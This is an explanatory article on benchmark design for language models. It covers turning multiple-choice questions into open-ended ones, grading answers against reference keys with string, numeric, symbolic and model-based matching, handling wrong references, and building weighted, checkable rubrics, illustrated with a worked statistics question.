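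Language models can do much of the rewriting. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of bias in medical question answering, had a model rewrite only the final sentence of each question, and only if that sentence did not already work without options. The prompt barred the model from hinting at the answer, changing the medical difficulty or adding new terms. The researchers checked 100 rewrites by hand. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a way to screen and rewrite in one step. A model first reasons about whether a question can be converted and, if so, writes a version with the same answer. This saves money, but the same model does both tasks, so a person should check a sample of its screening decisions and rewrites.

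A benchmark needs a stricter policy on doubtful questions than a training set does. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean internet company converted medical exam questions to train a model. It used a screening model to remove questions that needed a missing image, asked for an exception or the least likely option, or could not be answered from the question alone. If the screening model was uncertain, NAVER kept the question. A few bad questions probably do little harm among thousands of training examples. In a benchmark, each one may lower a good model's score, so a person should read the uncertain cases and discard any that remain in doubt.

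### One question in three versions

Here is a multiple-choice question about statistics, with B as the correct option:

> A trial tests a drug in 20 subgroups of patients, each at the 0.05 level. One subgroup gives p = 0.03. What is the best interpretation?
>
> A. The drug works in that subgroup.
> B. The result may well be a false positive, because the investigators ran 20 tests.
> C. There is a 3% chance that the drug has no effect in that subgroup.
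> D. The drug works in every subgroup, but most were too small to show it.

A statistical test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect. Without the options, the question fails both tests. A model could reply that the investigators should run a new trial in that subgroup. It could also say that the p-value of 0.03 is above 0.0025, the threshold given by a common correction for multiple tests (0.05/20). Both replies are sensible, but neither is a rewording of option B.

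A narrow version keeps the first sentence of the original and then asks, "How many false positives are expected if no effect exists?" The answer is 20 × 0.05 = 1 whether or not the tests are independent, and a grader can check it against the reference with almost no judgment. "How likely is at least one false positive?" is less suitable because its usual answer, $1 - 0.95^{20}$ or about 64%, assumes that the tests are independent. Tests on subgroups such as women and people over 65 usually aren't, because the subgroups share patients.

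The narrow version no longer requires the p-value and tests little more than multiplication. A model could answer it correctly and still recommend the drug for the subgroup with p = 0.03.

A broad version keeps the full scenario and asks, "What should the investigators conclude, and why?" This tests the judgment the original question was about, but grading the answers requires a rubric. The broad version may also need facts that the original could leave out. For example, the result would deserve more weight if the investigators had singled out this subgroup before the trial, so a model could fairly answer "it depends". The evaluator should therefore state in the question whether they had.

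The narrow version is enough to test whether a model knows how false positives add up, but only the broad version tests whether it would give sound advice. Using both can show whether a model that gives wrong advice lacked the fact or failed to apply it.

### How many questions survive

Myrzakhan and colleagues converted nine multiple-choice datasets to open-ended questions in 2024, using GPT-4 to select questions that could be answered without their options. GPT-4 first labeled each question suitable or unsuitable, and the researchers checked 100 questions from each group. About 5% of the accepted questions were unsuitable, but about 40% of the rejected ones were usable. Many of these had been rejected because they contained "Which of". To recover usable questions, the researchers had GPT-4 score the rejected ones from 1 to 10 and kept those that scored at least 5. In total, they kept 23,839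 of the 41,955 questions.

This filter tested whether a model could answer a question without the options, but not whether the question had only one answer. The weakness is clearest with HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. Most scenes can continue in many ways, yet 3,915 HellaSwag questions passed the filter. GPT-4's score on them fell from 91% with options to 24% without, compared with a drop from 84% to 66% on WinoGrande, where the model fills in a blank in a sentence. Myrzakhan and colleagues recognized the problem and left HellaSwag out of their final ranking.

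Chandak and colleagues reused the scoring prompt for MMLU-Pro with a newer model, DeepSeek V3, and kept only questions that scored at least 8. That cut about 12,000 questions to 5,500. The two human raters then reviewed 800 of these, balanced across subjects, and kept 493. They rejected 38% of questions that had passed a strict automatic filter, compared with 5% in the 2024 check. The two checks covered different questions, but the added requirement of a unique answer probably explains part of the gap.

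If the same share of all 5,500 questions had passed, about 3,400 would remain, or 28% of the original benchmark. This estimate is rough because the balanced sample had a different mix of subjects. For GPQA-Diamond, the raters read all 198 questions, discussed their disagreements, and kept 126, a loss of 36%. Chandak and colleagues say that filtering removed more than half of the data, which is true of MMLU-Pro but not of GPQA-Diamond.

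The remaining questions tend to be in science and mathematics, where answers are often numbers. MMLU-Pro has considerably fewer law, psychology and history questions than MMLU. A converted benchmark may therefore be a weak test of these subjects, even if it keeps the original name.

### Comparing the new score with the old one

The change in subject mix can distort a comparison even before the options are removed. Suppose a model scores 80% on science and 60% on law in multiple choice, and the original test has equal numbers of each, for an overall score of 70%. After filtering, four fifths of the questions are science, and the multiple-choice score rises to 76%. If removing the options then lowers the score by 20 points in both subjects, the new overall score is 56%. Comparing that with the published 70% makes the drop look like 14 points instead of 20.

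Chandak and colleagues avoid this by comparing the two formats on the questions they kept. An evaluator who rewords a question should also test models on the new wording with the options included. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of rewording with the effect of removing the options.

Chandak and colleagues suggest that filtering may matter less for rankings than for scores, because unanswerable questions can be treated as noise. Their own results give some reason for caution, since Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably in the ranking when the options were removed from the unfiltered MMLU-Pro, but not on the filtered set. Broken questions may hurt some models more than others, though the different mix of subjects in the two sets could also explain the difference.

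When questions haven't been filtered, a drop in accuracy after removing the options is hard to interpret. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they withheld the options. They used all 2,576 questions from their three sources, including 1,000 from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Only 55% of the MedMCQA questions in the 2024 project passed its filter, so some of the 31-point drop probably comes from questions that don't stand without options.

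Testing people on both formats helps to separate these causes. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, built FreeMedQA, a set of medical questions that each have a multiple-choice and a free-response version. Without options, scores fell by an average of 39 points for three models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, and by 22 points for people. Flawed questions should lower people's scores too, so they are unlikely to explain the models' whole drop. The 17-point difference is only a rough measure of how much more models depend on options, because whoever scores higher on multiple choice has more points to lose.

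OpenAI also used a human baseline when it converted 108 questions from ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice set by the research organization FutureHouse, to a short, open-ended format, which it considers harder and more realistic. Each question describes a laboratory procedure with a serious error and the failed result, and the respondent must say how to fix the procedure. The baseline from 19 scientists with PhDs was 54%, and every model in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 scored below it.

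The card gives no multiple-choice score on the same 108 questions, so readers can't tell how much the options affected the score. A failed experiment may also have more than one valid fix. If the reference answers include only one, the 54% may partly reflect valid answers that the grader rejected.

### TruthfulQA, converted the other way

Researchers designed TruthfulQA in 2021 for open-ended answers and later derived a multiple-choice version. Each question came with several correct and several incorrect reference answers. According to its creators' announcement *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, many were deliberate paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognize more of a model's possible responses.

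The multiple-choice version took one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones from these lists. At first, testers scored it by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Later it became common to show the model all the options at once, and incorrect options that paraphrased each other became a cue. If three options make the same claim and only one can be correct, all three must be wrong. For the two-option version that replaced it, the creators chose the incorrect answers by hand, matching them to the correct ones in format and length where they could.

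The creators doubt that models had exploited the paraphrases much, partly because nearly all models scored higher with two options. That is weak evidence, because a random guess is right half the time with two options and at most a fifth of the time with five or six. The high correlation between models' scores on the two versions is better evidence. The original lists remain useful for open-ended grading, where paraphrases help the grader and the tested model never sees them.

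## Grading short answers against a reference

Once a question can be answered without its multiple-choice options and has a reference answer, a grader compares each response with that reference. The simplest method is to check whether the two strings match exactly. Looser methods accept more phrasings of a correct answer, but they also accept more wrong answers.

### From exact strings to meaning

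Exact string matching passes a response only if it has the same characters as the reference. The reference for the nitrogen question is "0 J/K", so a response of "0" would fail. Evaluators can loosen the rule by searching for the reference anywhere in the response, but this can pass wrong responses. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. The response "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is wrong, but a search for "Wout Weghorst" would pass it.

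A numeric tolerance passes any number close enough to the reference. Chandak and colleagues divide the difference between the two numbers by their mean and require a result below 1%. This works for measurements but not for years, since an answer of 1990 would pass when the reference is 2000, a difference of only 0.5%. The rule also fails when the reference is zero. If a model's rounding leaves 0.0001 J/K instead of 0 J/K, the difference is twice the mean, so the answer is rejected for an error of 200%. An LLM grader may catch these mistakes, which a program applying the rule would miss.

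A symbolic equivalence check uses software, such as the open-source library Math-Verify, to test whether two expressions are mathematically equal. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference is $2\sqrt{2}$ and the model answered $\sqrt{8}$. A symbolic check correctly passes this answer, which a string match would fail. But if the task had been to simplify $\sqrt{8}$, a model could return $\sqrt{8}$ unchanged and still pass. The software can also fail a correct answer because it can't parse the notation or the model used a different letter for the same quantity.

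Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *TheoPhysEval*, a test of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Where the natural answer was a formula, they added values for the physical quantities and asked for a number. For example, one problem asks how fast axions (hypothetical particles) turn into light in a solid. The added text gives the refractive index, the axion's speed and other values, and asks for the rate at two axion masses. They also gave values for irrelevant quantities, presumably so that the list would not reveal which ones belong in the formula.

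Answer matching is the loosest method, because a language model compares meanings. The model can accept "none" for "0 J/K", convert units and recognize paraphrases. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM graders often rejected responses that listed the right values in a different order from the reference, even when the order did not matter, and also rejected correct expressions that only needed simplifying. Graders also accept wrong answers. Liu and colleagues collected more than 30 patterns behind graders' mistakes, including intervals with a wrong endpoint, such as $0 \le x \le 1$ where the reference is $0 \le x < 1$.

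An evaluator should use the strictest grading method that still accepts the correct answers models write, and this method may vary by question. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial certification exams, uses a program to extract the letter from multiple-choice answers and a language model to judge whether short answers are equivalent to the reference. It scores forms by the share of blanks that match the key.

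### Why a reference makes grading easier

A grader without a reference often has to solve the question itself to judge whether a response is correct. If it made Gemma's mistake on the nitrogen question and left out the surroundings, it would accept 2.89 J/K. A grader with the reference can reject that answer without using any thermodynamics.

Yan and colleagues had 12 language models grade the same responses with and without a reference answer. Eleven were less accurate without it, by 6 to 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy, for example, fell from 96% to 79%. The twelfth, a model with one billion parameters, graded worse than chance either way.

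The advantage disappears when a task has many different correct outputs. If the task is to produce a graph that contains a loop, for example, it is better to have a program check the response directly. Chandak and colleagues also mention proofs, since it can be hard to tell whether two proofs of a theorem are equivalent. They exclude translation, summarization and coding from answer matching for similar reasons.

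### How well matching agrees with other grading

Chandak and colleagues compared several methods on the hardest level of MATH. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the questions and used Math-Verify's grades of its free-form answers as the ground truth.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
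| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option with the highest probability | 0.07 |

The small Qwen model has about 1.7 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, so access to the reference mattered far more than the grader's size.

In the option-by-option method, the model sees one option at a time and scores only if it accepts the correct one and rejects all the others. This gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but pi was only 0.43. The two methods often disagreed about which questions the model had got right, but the errors cancelled out, so comparing only the averages would have hidden the disagreement.

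For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a program could not determine which responses were correct, so two of the researchers graded responses from four models by hand, using web search and calculators. They graded 800 responses on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond, then calculated agreement on the questions that had passed their filter. Given a reference answer, recent DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and Qwen3-4B came close. Models that judged without a reference agreed less with the human grades, and multiple-choice results agreed even less. When DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct.

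These results are good evidence that language models can compare a response with a reference, but weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct. The human graders also compared responses with the reference, because few people could solve such a wide range of questions, and they applied the same 1% tolerance as the LLM grader. If the reference was wrong, the human graders and the LLM grader would probably make the same mistake, while a judge that spotted the error without the reference would be marked down for disagreeing with the human graders.

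In the same study, matching with DeepSeek V3 cost no more than multiple choice, and matching with the smaller Llama 4 Scout cost less. The ranking of the tested models shifted slightly, but not significantly, depending on whether DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B did the matching, so a leaderboard should use the same matcher for every model.

### Models trained to grade

Some developers train language models to compare responses with references. The xVerify models, which have up to 9 billion parameters, were trained on GPT-4o's verdicts. CompassVerifier, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes in sizes from 3 to 32 billion parameters. Its training data included different ways of writing the same formula and examples based on mistakes that experts had found in earlier grading.

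Liu and colleagues tested CompassVerifier on VerifierBench, their own set of 2,817 responses. The largest CompassVerifier model was right 91% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4.1, a much more general model. It did best on factual knowledge (95%) and worst on mathematics (84%). About 7% of the items in VerifierBench have a third label, "invalid", for responses that break off or repeat themselves and for questions with a faulty reference.

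The comparison favours CompassVerifier, because its training data came from the same collection of responses as VerifierBench. Liu and colleagues also removed responses on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, so those models score lower on the benchmark than they would on ordinary responses.

VerifyBench gives a more independent comparison. Its standard set has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response. Its Hard set has 1,000 responses, and for each one, five language models had split three to two about whether the response was correct. People judged 709 of them incorrect. The first row below shows the score of a grader that rejects every response.

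| Grader | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every response | 50% | 71% |
| Math-Verify | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 72% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 93% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 88% |

On the Hard set, GPT-4o barely beat a grader that rejects everything. Qwen3-32B did no better, but it was one of the five models whose disagreements defined the set, so its score is artificially low. Math-Verify's score was probably helped by the large share of wrong responses, since it marks anything it can't parse as wrong. On the standard set, it graded 86% of numerical answers correctly but only 52% of answers in words, which is close to guessing.

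The specialist models are therefore useful mainly because they are small. CompassVerifier-32B has about a quarter of the parameters of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and it matched that model on hard cases but scored lower on ordinary ones. An evaluator who can afford a strong general model has little reason to switch to a specialist. *JFinBench*, from November 2026, used the general model GPT-5.1 as its grader, and scores were very similar when Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same responses.

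### Three short-answer benchmarks

SimpleQA's grader is a language model that is given the question, the reference and the response, and returns one of three verdicts. "Correct" means the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. "Incorrect" means the response contradicts the reference, even if the contradiction is hedged. "Not attempted" covers responses that neither give the full answer nor contradict it, such as "I don't know". Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each verdict and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300.

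The third verdict makes it possible to treat an honest refusal differently from an error. If $c$ is the number of correct answers, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $n$ the number not attempted, SimpleQA's summary score is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

In the original tests, GPT-4o answered 38% of questions correctly and almost never declined, for an $F$ of 38%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly but declined 35%, which raised its $F$ to 35%. The formula still encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess with a better than even chance of being right always raises the expected score. Any guess with a chance above $F/2$ also raises it, so GPT-4o would have gained from guesses with a 20% chance. They suggest instead subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model has to be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score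 above zero.

The test instructions also affect these numbers. The research group Epoch AI runs a revised version of the benchmark, and according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the prompt calls the test a guessing game and says there is "no penalty for being wrong". The resulting score measures how much a model can recall when pushed to answer, but not whether it declines when it should.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions across dozens of academic subjects. Some are multiple-choice and the rest are short-answer, so the overall score combines the two formats. *AgentFugue* (2026), which tested AI agents on 200 of the questions, reports that the official grader is a language model that accepts equivalent forms of the answer.

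BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark's 1,266 questions as hard to solve but with short answers that are easy to verify. *FALCA* (2026) notes that an agent may have to rule out candidates that meet only some of a question's conditions. The grader, however, only has to compare a name or a date with the reference. This comparison is reliable only if each question has one correct answer. If a second person or film also met every condition, the grader would fail an agent that found it.

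Papers that report BrowseComp scores do not always use the same questions or grader. *BrowseMaster* (2025), for example, used 200 randomly chosen questions and graded the answers with xVerify-9B. Small differences between papers' scores may therefore come from the sample or the grader.

### Hedged and multiple answers

An unsure model may offer several answers to raise the chance that one matches the reference. SimpleQA's grading prompt uses the example of Barack Obama's daughters, Malia and Sasha. A model might answer that they are either Malia and Sasha or Malia and Jackie, which the original instructions marked incorrect. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, changed the verdict to "not attempted" unless the response settles on one candidate, in which case the grader judges only that candidate.

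Neither rule gives credit for listing possibilities, but Chandak and colleagues' instructions are less strict. They let a response include "additional possible correct answers" beyond the reference and tell the grader not to assess whether the response is correct. A grader following both instructions literally might pass a response that adds a wrong answer to the right one. Anyone who reuses the prompt should add a rule that the response must give a single final answer.

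To find unclear rules, Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each response ten times, with its randomness set high, and read the responses whose verdicts varied most. They found four common causes of this variation: extra information, approximate numbers, claims that the information does not exist, and soft refusals. High randomness exaggerates how often verdicts would vary in normal use, so the method is better for improving the grader's instructions than for estimating its error rate.

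### What to store with the reference

Graders mark many correct answers wrong because the reference does not specify what counts as equivalent. SimpleQA's original grading prompt required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, but one of its examples accepted 1.75 m for a height of 1.73 m. Haas and colleagues removed the rule and stored an accepted range with each numerical answer. Small counts and inherently exact quantities must match exactly, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%.

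One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference is 8,282, and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. A model's answer of 8,333, which failed under the old rule, now passes. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's $F$ from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. Some of that increase may come from ranges that are too wide. The range for visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 allows an error of more than 100,000, although the question asks for the "exact number".

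A grader should normally accept an equivalent answer in different units or a different form, such as 1,500 m for 1.5 km or $\sqrt{8}$ for $2\sqrt{2}$. It should reject these answers if the question tests whether the model can convert to kilometres or simplify the root.

When a question has several correct answers, the evaluator should record whether the response needs all of them or just one, because the grader can't tell from a list of answers alone. Liu and colleagues list both cases among the patterns that mislead graders. For example, if the reference lists three structures in the small intestine, "jejunum" should pass when the question asks for one structure but fail when it asks for all of them.

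### Wrong answer keys

No comparison method can compensate for a wrong reference. To estimate how common such errors are in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, then read the 56 responses that the grader failed. Fifteen were correct and had been misgraded, and 13 were wrong or incomplete. The other 28 revealed a problem with the question or its reference, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. For example, one question asked for the date of an event that happened in both 2014 and 2015. The researchers did not check the 944 responses that passed, so the estimate assumes that the grader wrongly passed none of them.

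Haas and colleagues found more problems, removing 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources disagreed. Their standards may have been stricter, but how they selected questions probably explains part of the gap. In earlier steps, they had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. When a reference is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, so favouring questions that models fail also favours questions with wrong references.

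Wrong references matter more as models improve. If 3% of references are wrong and the grader marks every right answer to those questions wrong, then wrong references cause less than 2% of the recorded failures of a model that knows 38% of the answers, but about 60% for a model that knows 98%.

*TheoPhysEval* shows how wrong reference answers can understate a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems. Chandra and colleagues asked the physicists who had written these problems to recheck them, and the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each wrong reference would have lowered the score by two percentage points.

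Evaluators should therefore read the strongest models' failures before publishing a score, preferably with the person who wrote the reference. Checking only failures can bias the result upward, because nobody rechecks the responses that wrongly passed. Wrong passes were unlikely in *TheoPhysEval*, where most answers were numbers that a model could hardly guess, but they are a real risk when answers are yes-or-no or common names. If evaluators correct a reference, they should regrade all earlier responses from every model against it.

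A reference can also be right but incomplete. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues discovered that two of their problems did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one number could be correct. They extended the answer key to cover the conventions the tested models had chosen. A later model could choose another valid convention and be marked wrong, so anyone who reruns the test should check those two problems by hand.

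## Writing a rubric that can be checked

Unlike a short factual question, the broad version of the subgroup question needs a rubric. With the missing detail about planning added, the question reads:

> A trial tests a drug in 20 subgroups of patients, each at the 0.05 level. The investigators did not single out any subgroup in advance. One subgroup gives p = 0.03. What should the investigators conclude, and why?

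To write a rubric, the author first states which ability the question measures, then collects good and bad answers, writes criteria, assigns points and penalties, tests the rubric on new answers, revises it, and freezes the final version.

### The ability and the sample answers

One sentence is enough to state the ability being tested, as long as it rules something out. For the subgroup question, it could be "The model can judge how much evidence a single significant result provides when many tests were run." That sentence leaves out good prose and knowledge of drug regulation, so the rubric gives no points for them.

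A rubric author who misjudges the ability being tested can reward the wrong answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked for Java code to convert any SQL query to MongoDB, which is unrealistic. Human annotators wrote a rubric that required the answer to admit this and say which queries the code supports. A model wrote a rubric that required particular libraries and assumed the code could convert every query. Under the model's rubric, a partial converter that claimed to handle everything scored higher than an honest answer that covered a stated subset.

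Sample answers show rubric writers which mistakes models make. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers to hard questions from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM graders. Its accuracy was 55.6% without a rubric and 42.9% when it first wrote a rubric from the question alone. When it also saw sample answers before writing the rubric, accuracy rose to 66.8%. Ties may explain why accuracy fell below 50% with the question-only rubrics, since the method prefers an answer only if its total score is strictly higher. On a larger set of human preferences, even the rubrics based on sample answers did slightly worse than no rubric, at 64.7% against 67.1%.

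A rubric author who consults sample answers risks turning accidental features of those answers into requirements. *Rubricon*, which generates rubrics automatically, tried having a model compare responses with an expert's answer and convert the differences into criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which would penalize other correct answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by having people write rubrics without seeing any responses. A reasonable compromise is to write the essential criteria from the question alone, then read a range of answers and add criteria for mistakes and omissions that the draft would miss.

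### Four tests for a criterion

A verifiable criterion should contain one condition, include any fact the grader needs, rely only on evidence the grader can see, and not depend on the grader's taste. For each requirement, the table shows a criterion that fails it and a corrected version.

| Test | Bad | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | "Explains the multiple-comparisons problem and gives a corrected threshold" | Two criteria, each with its own points |
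| Fixed factual reference | "Gives the correct number of expected false positives" | "States that 20 such tests produce about one false positive on average if the drug has no effect" |
| Evidence available to the grader | "Applies the correction that the trial's protocol requires" | "Applies a correction for 20 tests, such as a threshold of 0.0025" |
| No appeal to taste | "Is suitably cautious" | "Says that the result could be due to chance" |

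How much evidence a grader has depends on the setup. *Rubricon* gives its grader only the response and one criterion, without the question or the rest of the rubric, so each criterion has to make sense by itself. A criterion such as "Gives the threshold mentioned above" would fail because it refers to text the grader doesn't have.

Combining several conditions in one criterion measurably affects scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' conversations with models. Many of these criteria ask for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Suppose a 6-point criterion lists three items. If it asks for at least one, an answer with one item earns all 6 points, but it would earn only 2 if the criterion were split into three worth 2 points each. If it asks for all three,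 an answer with two items earns nothing, but it would earn 4 after the split.

Dixit and Hosseini split the bundles this way and regraded the same responses. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting "all" criteria raised them by 19. Over the whole benchmark, six models' scores fell by about 1 to 3 points and their ranking stayed the same. A bundled criterion can still be right, because a physician may mean that any one of three warnings is enough. *Rubricon*'s guide gives the example of a building's coordinates, where a single criterion should require both latitude and longitude because one is of little use without the other.

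The wording of a rubric's levels can also cause graders to disagree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), automated judges applied top levels such as "Entirely accurate" sometimes more strictly than human raters and sometimes less. A level such as "contains no factual error that would change the conclusion" leaves less room for disagreement, though the study did not test whether rewording would help.

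### A rubric for the subgroup question

The rubric below has 10 points and one penalty. The middle column is a summary for people, and the grader receives the full wording.

| Points | Summary | Wording for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | Names the multiple-comparisons problem | Explains that running 20 tests makes a false positive likely even if the drug has no effect. The answer need not use the term "multiple comparisons". |
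| +2 | Expects one false positive | States that 20 tests at the 0.05 level produce about one false positive on average if the drug has no effect. |
| +2 | Gives a corrected threshold | Gives a significance threshold corrected for 20 tests, such as 0.0025. |
| +2 | Asks for confirmation | Says that the investigators need new data before acting on the result. |
| −4 | Treats the effect as established | States that the drug works in this subgroup, or recommends using it there, because of this result. |

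Here are two answers to score. Answer A:

> This is weak evidence. With 20 tests at the 0.05 level, you would expect one false positive even if the drug did nothing, so a p-value of 0.03 is no surprise. The investigators should run a new trial in this subgroup before anyone changes treatment.

Answer B:

> The drug works in this subgroup, because 0.03 is below 0.05, and doctors can start prescribing it to these patients. The paper should list multiple comparisons as a limitation. A later trial could confirm the size of the benefit.

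| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the problem | 4 | 0 |
| Expects one false positive | 2 | 0 |
| Gives a corrected threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Asks for confirmation | 2 | 0 |
| Treats the effect as established | 0 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | −4 |

The full wording matters for answer B. A grader who saw only the summaries could give it 4 points for naming the problem and 2 for mentioning confirmation, leaving 2 after the penalty. But B uses the term without explaining it, and it recommends the drug before the later trial.

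### Dependent criteria and double counting

An answer that expects one false positive will nearly always also earn the 4 points for explaining the problem. The two criteria are dependent but still measure different things, because many answers explain the problem without giving a number. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests removing one criterion and checking whether anything changes besides the points. For example, "code compiles" and "code passes the tests" are dependent but distinct, while "clear writing" and "easy to understand" are duplicates.

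Duplicates can make a total less reliable. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* derives an upper limit on the probability that a rubric's totals favour the worse of two answers. In simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}\right)$$

where $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ holds each criterion's average tendency to favour the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. Take two equally useful criteria with independent errors of variance 1 and equal weights. The fraction is $(2\mu)^2/2 = 2\mu^2$. Adding an exact copy of one of them gives $(3\mu)^2/5 = 1.8\mu^2$. The limit on the error gets worse, because the copy doubles the effect of one criterion's mistakes without adding information. On JudgeBench, reducing the weight of correlated criteria raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3%.

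A penalty can also cause double counting. In the subgroup rubric, an answer that treats the effect as established will rarely ask for confirmation, so it usually loses 6 points for what is mostly one mistake. That seems fair here because acting on the false positive could harm patients, but the author should choose the total loss deliberately.

### Penalties and weights

Once a rubric has penalties, the score should divide by the positive points only. The simple formula of earned weight over total weight would divide by $10 - 4 = 6$ and give a perfect answer 167%. *Rubricon* uses

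$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

which gives answer A 80% and answer B −40%. Many evaluators then set negative scores to zero. This keeps one disastrous answer from cancelling several good ones, but it also hides the difference between a useless answer and a harmful one.

Penalizing an error is usually better than awarding points for avoiding it, and the penalty should cover a specific error that models actually make. If the rubric instead awarded 4 points for *not* treating the effect as established, every total would rise by 4, and the ranking would stay the same before any negative totals were rounded up to zero. But a blank answer would earn 4 of 14 points, or 29%. *Rubricon* removes many criteria of this kind because an evasive answer can pass them.

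A criterion's weight should reflect how much it matters to the ability being tested. *Rubricon* labels each criterion critical, major or minor, worth 5, 3 or 1 points respectively. Aich and colleagues suggest checking how much of the score an answer can keep after failing one essential requirement. In one of their examples, the task is to recommend whether to freeze a project, but the rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, a measurement and clear headings, and only 1 for the right recommendation. An answer with the wrong recommendation can still get 15 of 16 points, or 94%. In the subgroup rubric, an answer that doesn't explain the problem can get at most 6 of 10.

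Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, a panel of five personas, all played by GPT-5.5, judged which criteria were essential, so the finding is a reason to check weights but not strong evidence that the experts had them backwards.

### Averages and pass marks

An evaluator can average the scores or report the share of answers that reach a pass mark, and the choice can change which model looks better. Suppose one model scores 7 on every question, while another scores 10 on half and 4 on the other half. Both average 7. The second model passes half the time whether the pass mark is 7 or 8, but the first passes every time at 7 and never at 8.

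An average score suits comparisons of general quality, but a pass mark is better for deciding whether to use a model, because a very good answer doesn't make up for a dangerous one. The rubric's author should set the pass mark before seeing the models' scores and be able to explain the choice. For the subgroup rubric, 7 is a natural choice, because an answer that fails to explain the problem or treats the effect as established can get at most 6. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how models use software tools, sets its pass mark at 75% of the required claims.

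If an answer must pass every criterion, a long rubric can fail many good answers. If twelve independent criteria each pass 95% of good answers, only $0.95^{12}$, or 54%, of good answers will pass them all. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), six hand-written checks passed 96% of correct reports, while twelve model-written checks passed 4%. Both sets rejected every flawed report. Presenting the same checks as a paragraph or as 1-to-5 scales made little difference, so the content of the checks made the standard too strict.

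### Valid answers the author did not foresee

The 0.0025 in the threshold criterion comes from the Bonferroni correction, and a strict grader might reject any answer that doesn't give that number. A model could instead use the Šidák correction and get 0.00256, or multiply the p-value by 20 and report an adjusted value of 0.6, which leads to the same conclusion without a new threshold. It could also propose testing whether the drug's effect differs between subgroups at all, which many statisticians would prefer.

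*Rubricon*'s instructions include two questions that help find such problems. Could an answer satisfy the criterion and still be wrong about the central question? Could an answer be right about the central question and fail the criterion? Both answers are yes for the threshold, because a model could give 0.0025 and still recommend the drug, while answer A is sound without any threshold. *Rubricon* would drop such a criterion or give it a low weight. Two points are defensible because a correction shows extra knowledge, but the wording should accept "a threshold or p-value adjusted for 20 tests, or another valid method of accounting for them". The rubric's author can list the known methods and have a person review any others.

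Criteria that require a specific number need care if the question doesn't give enough information to calculate it. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for asking about the rate, while the model-written rubric checked the calculation and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

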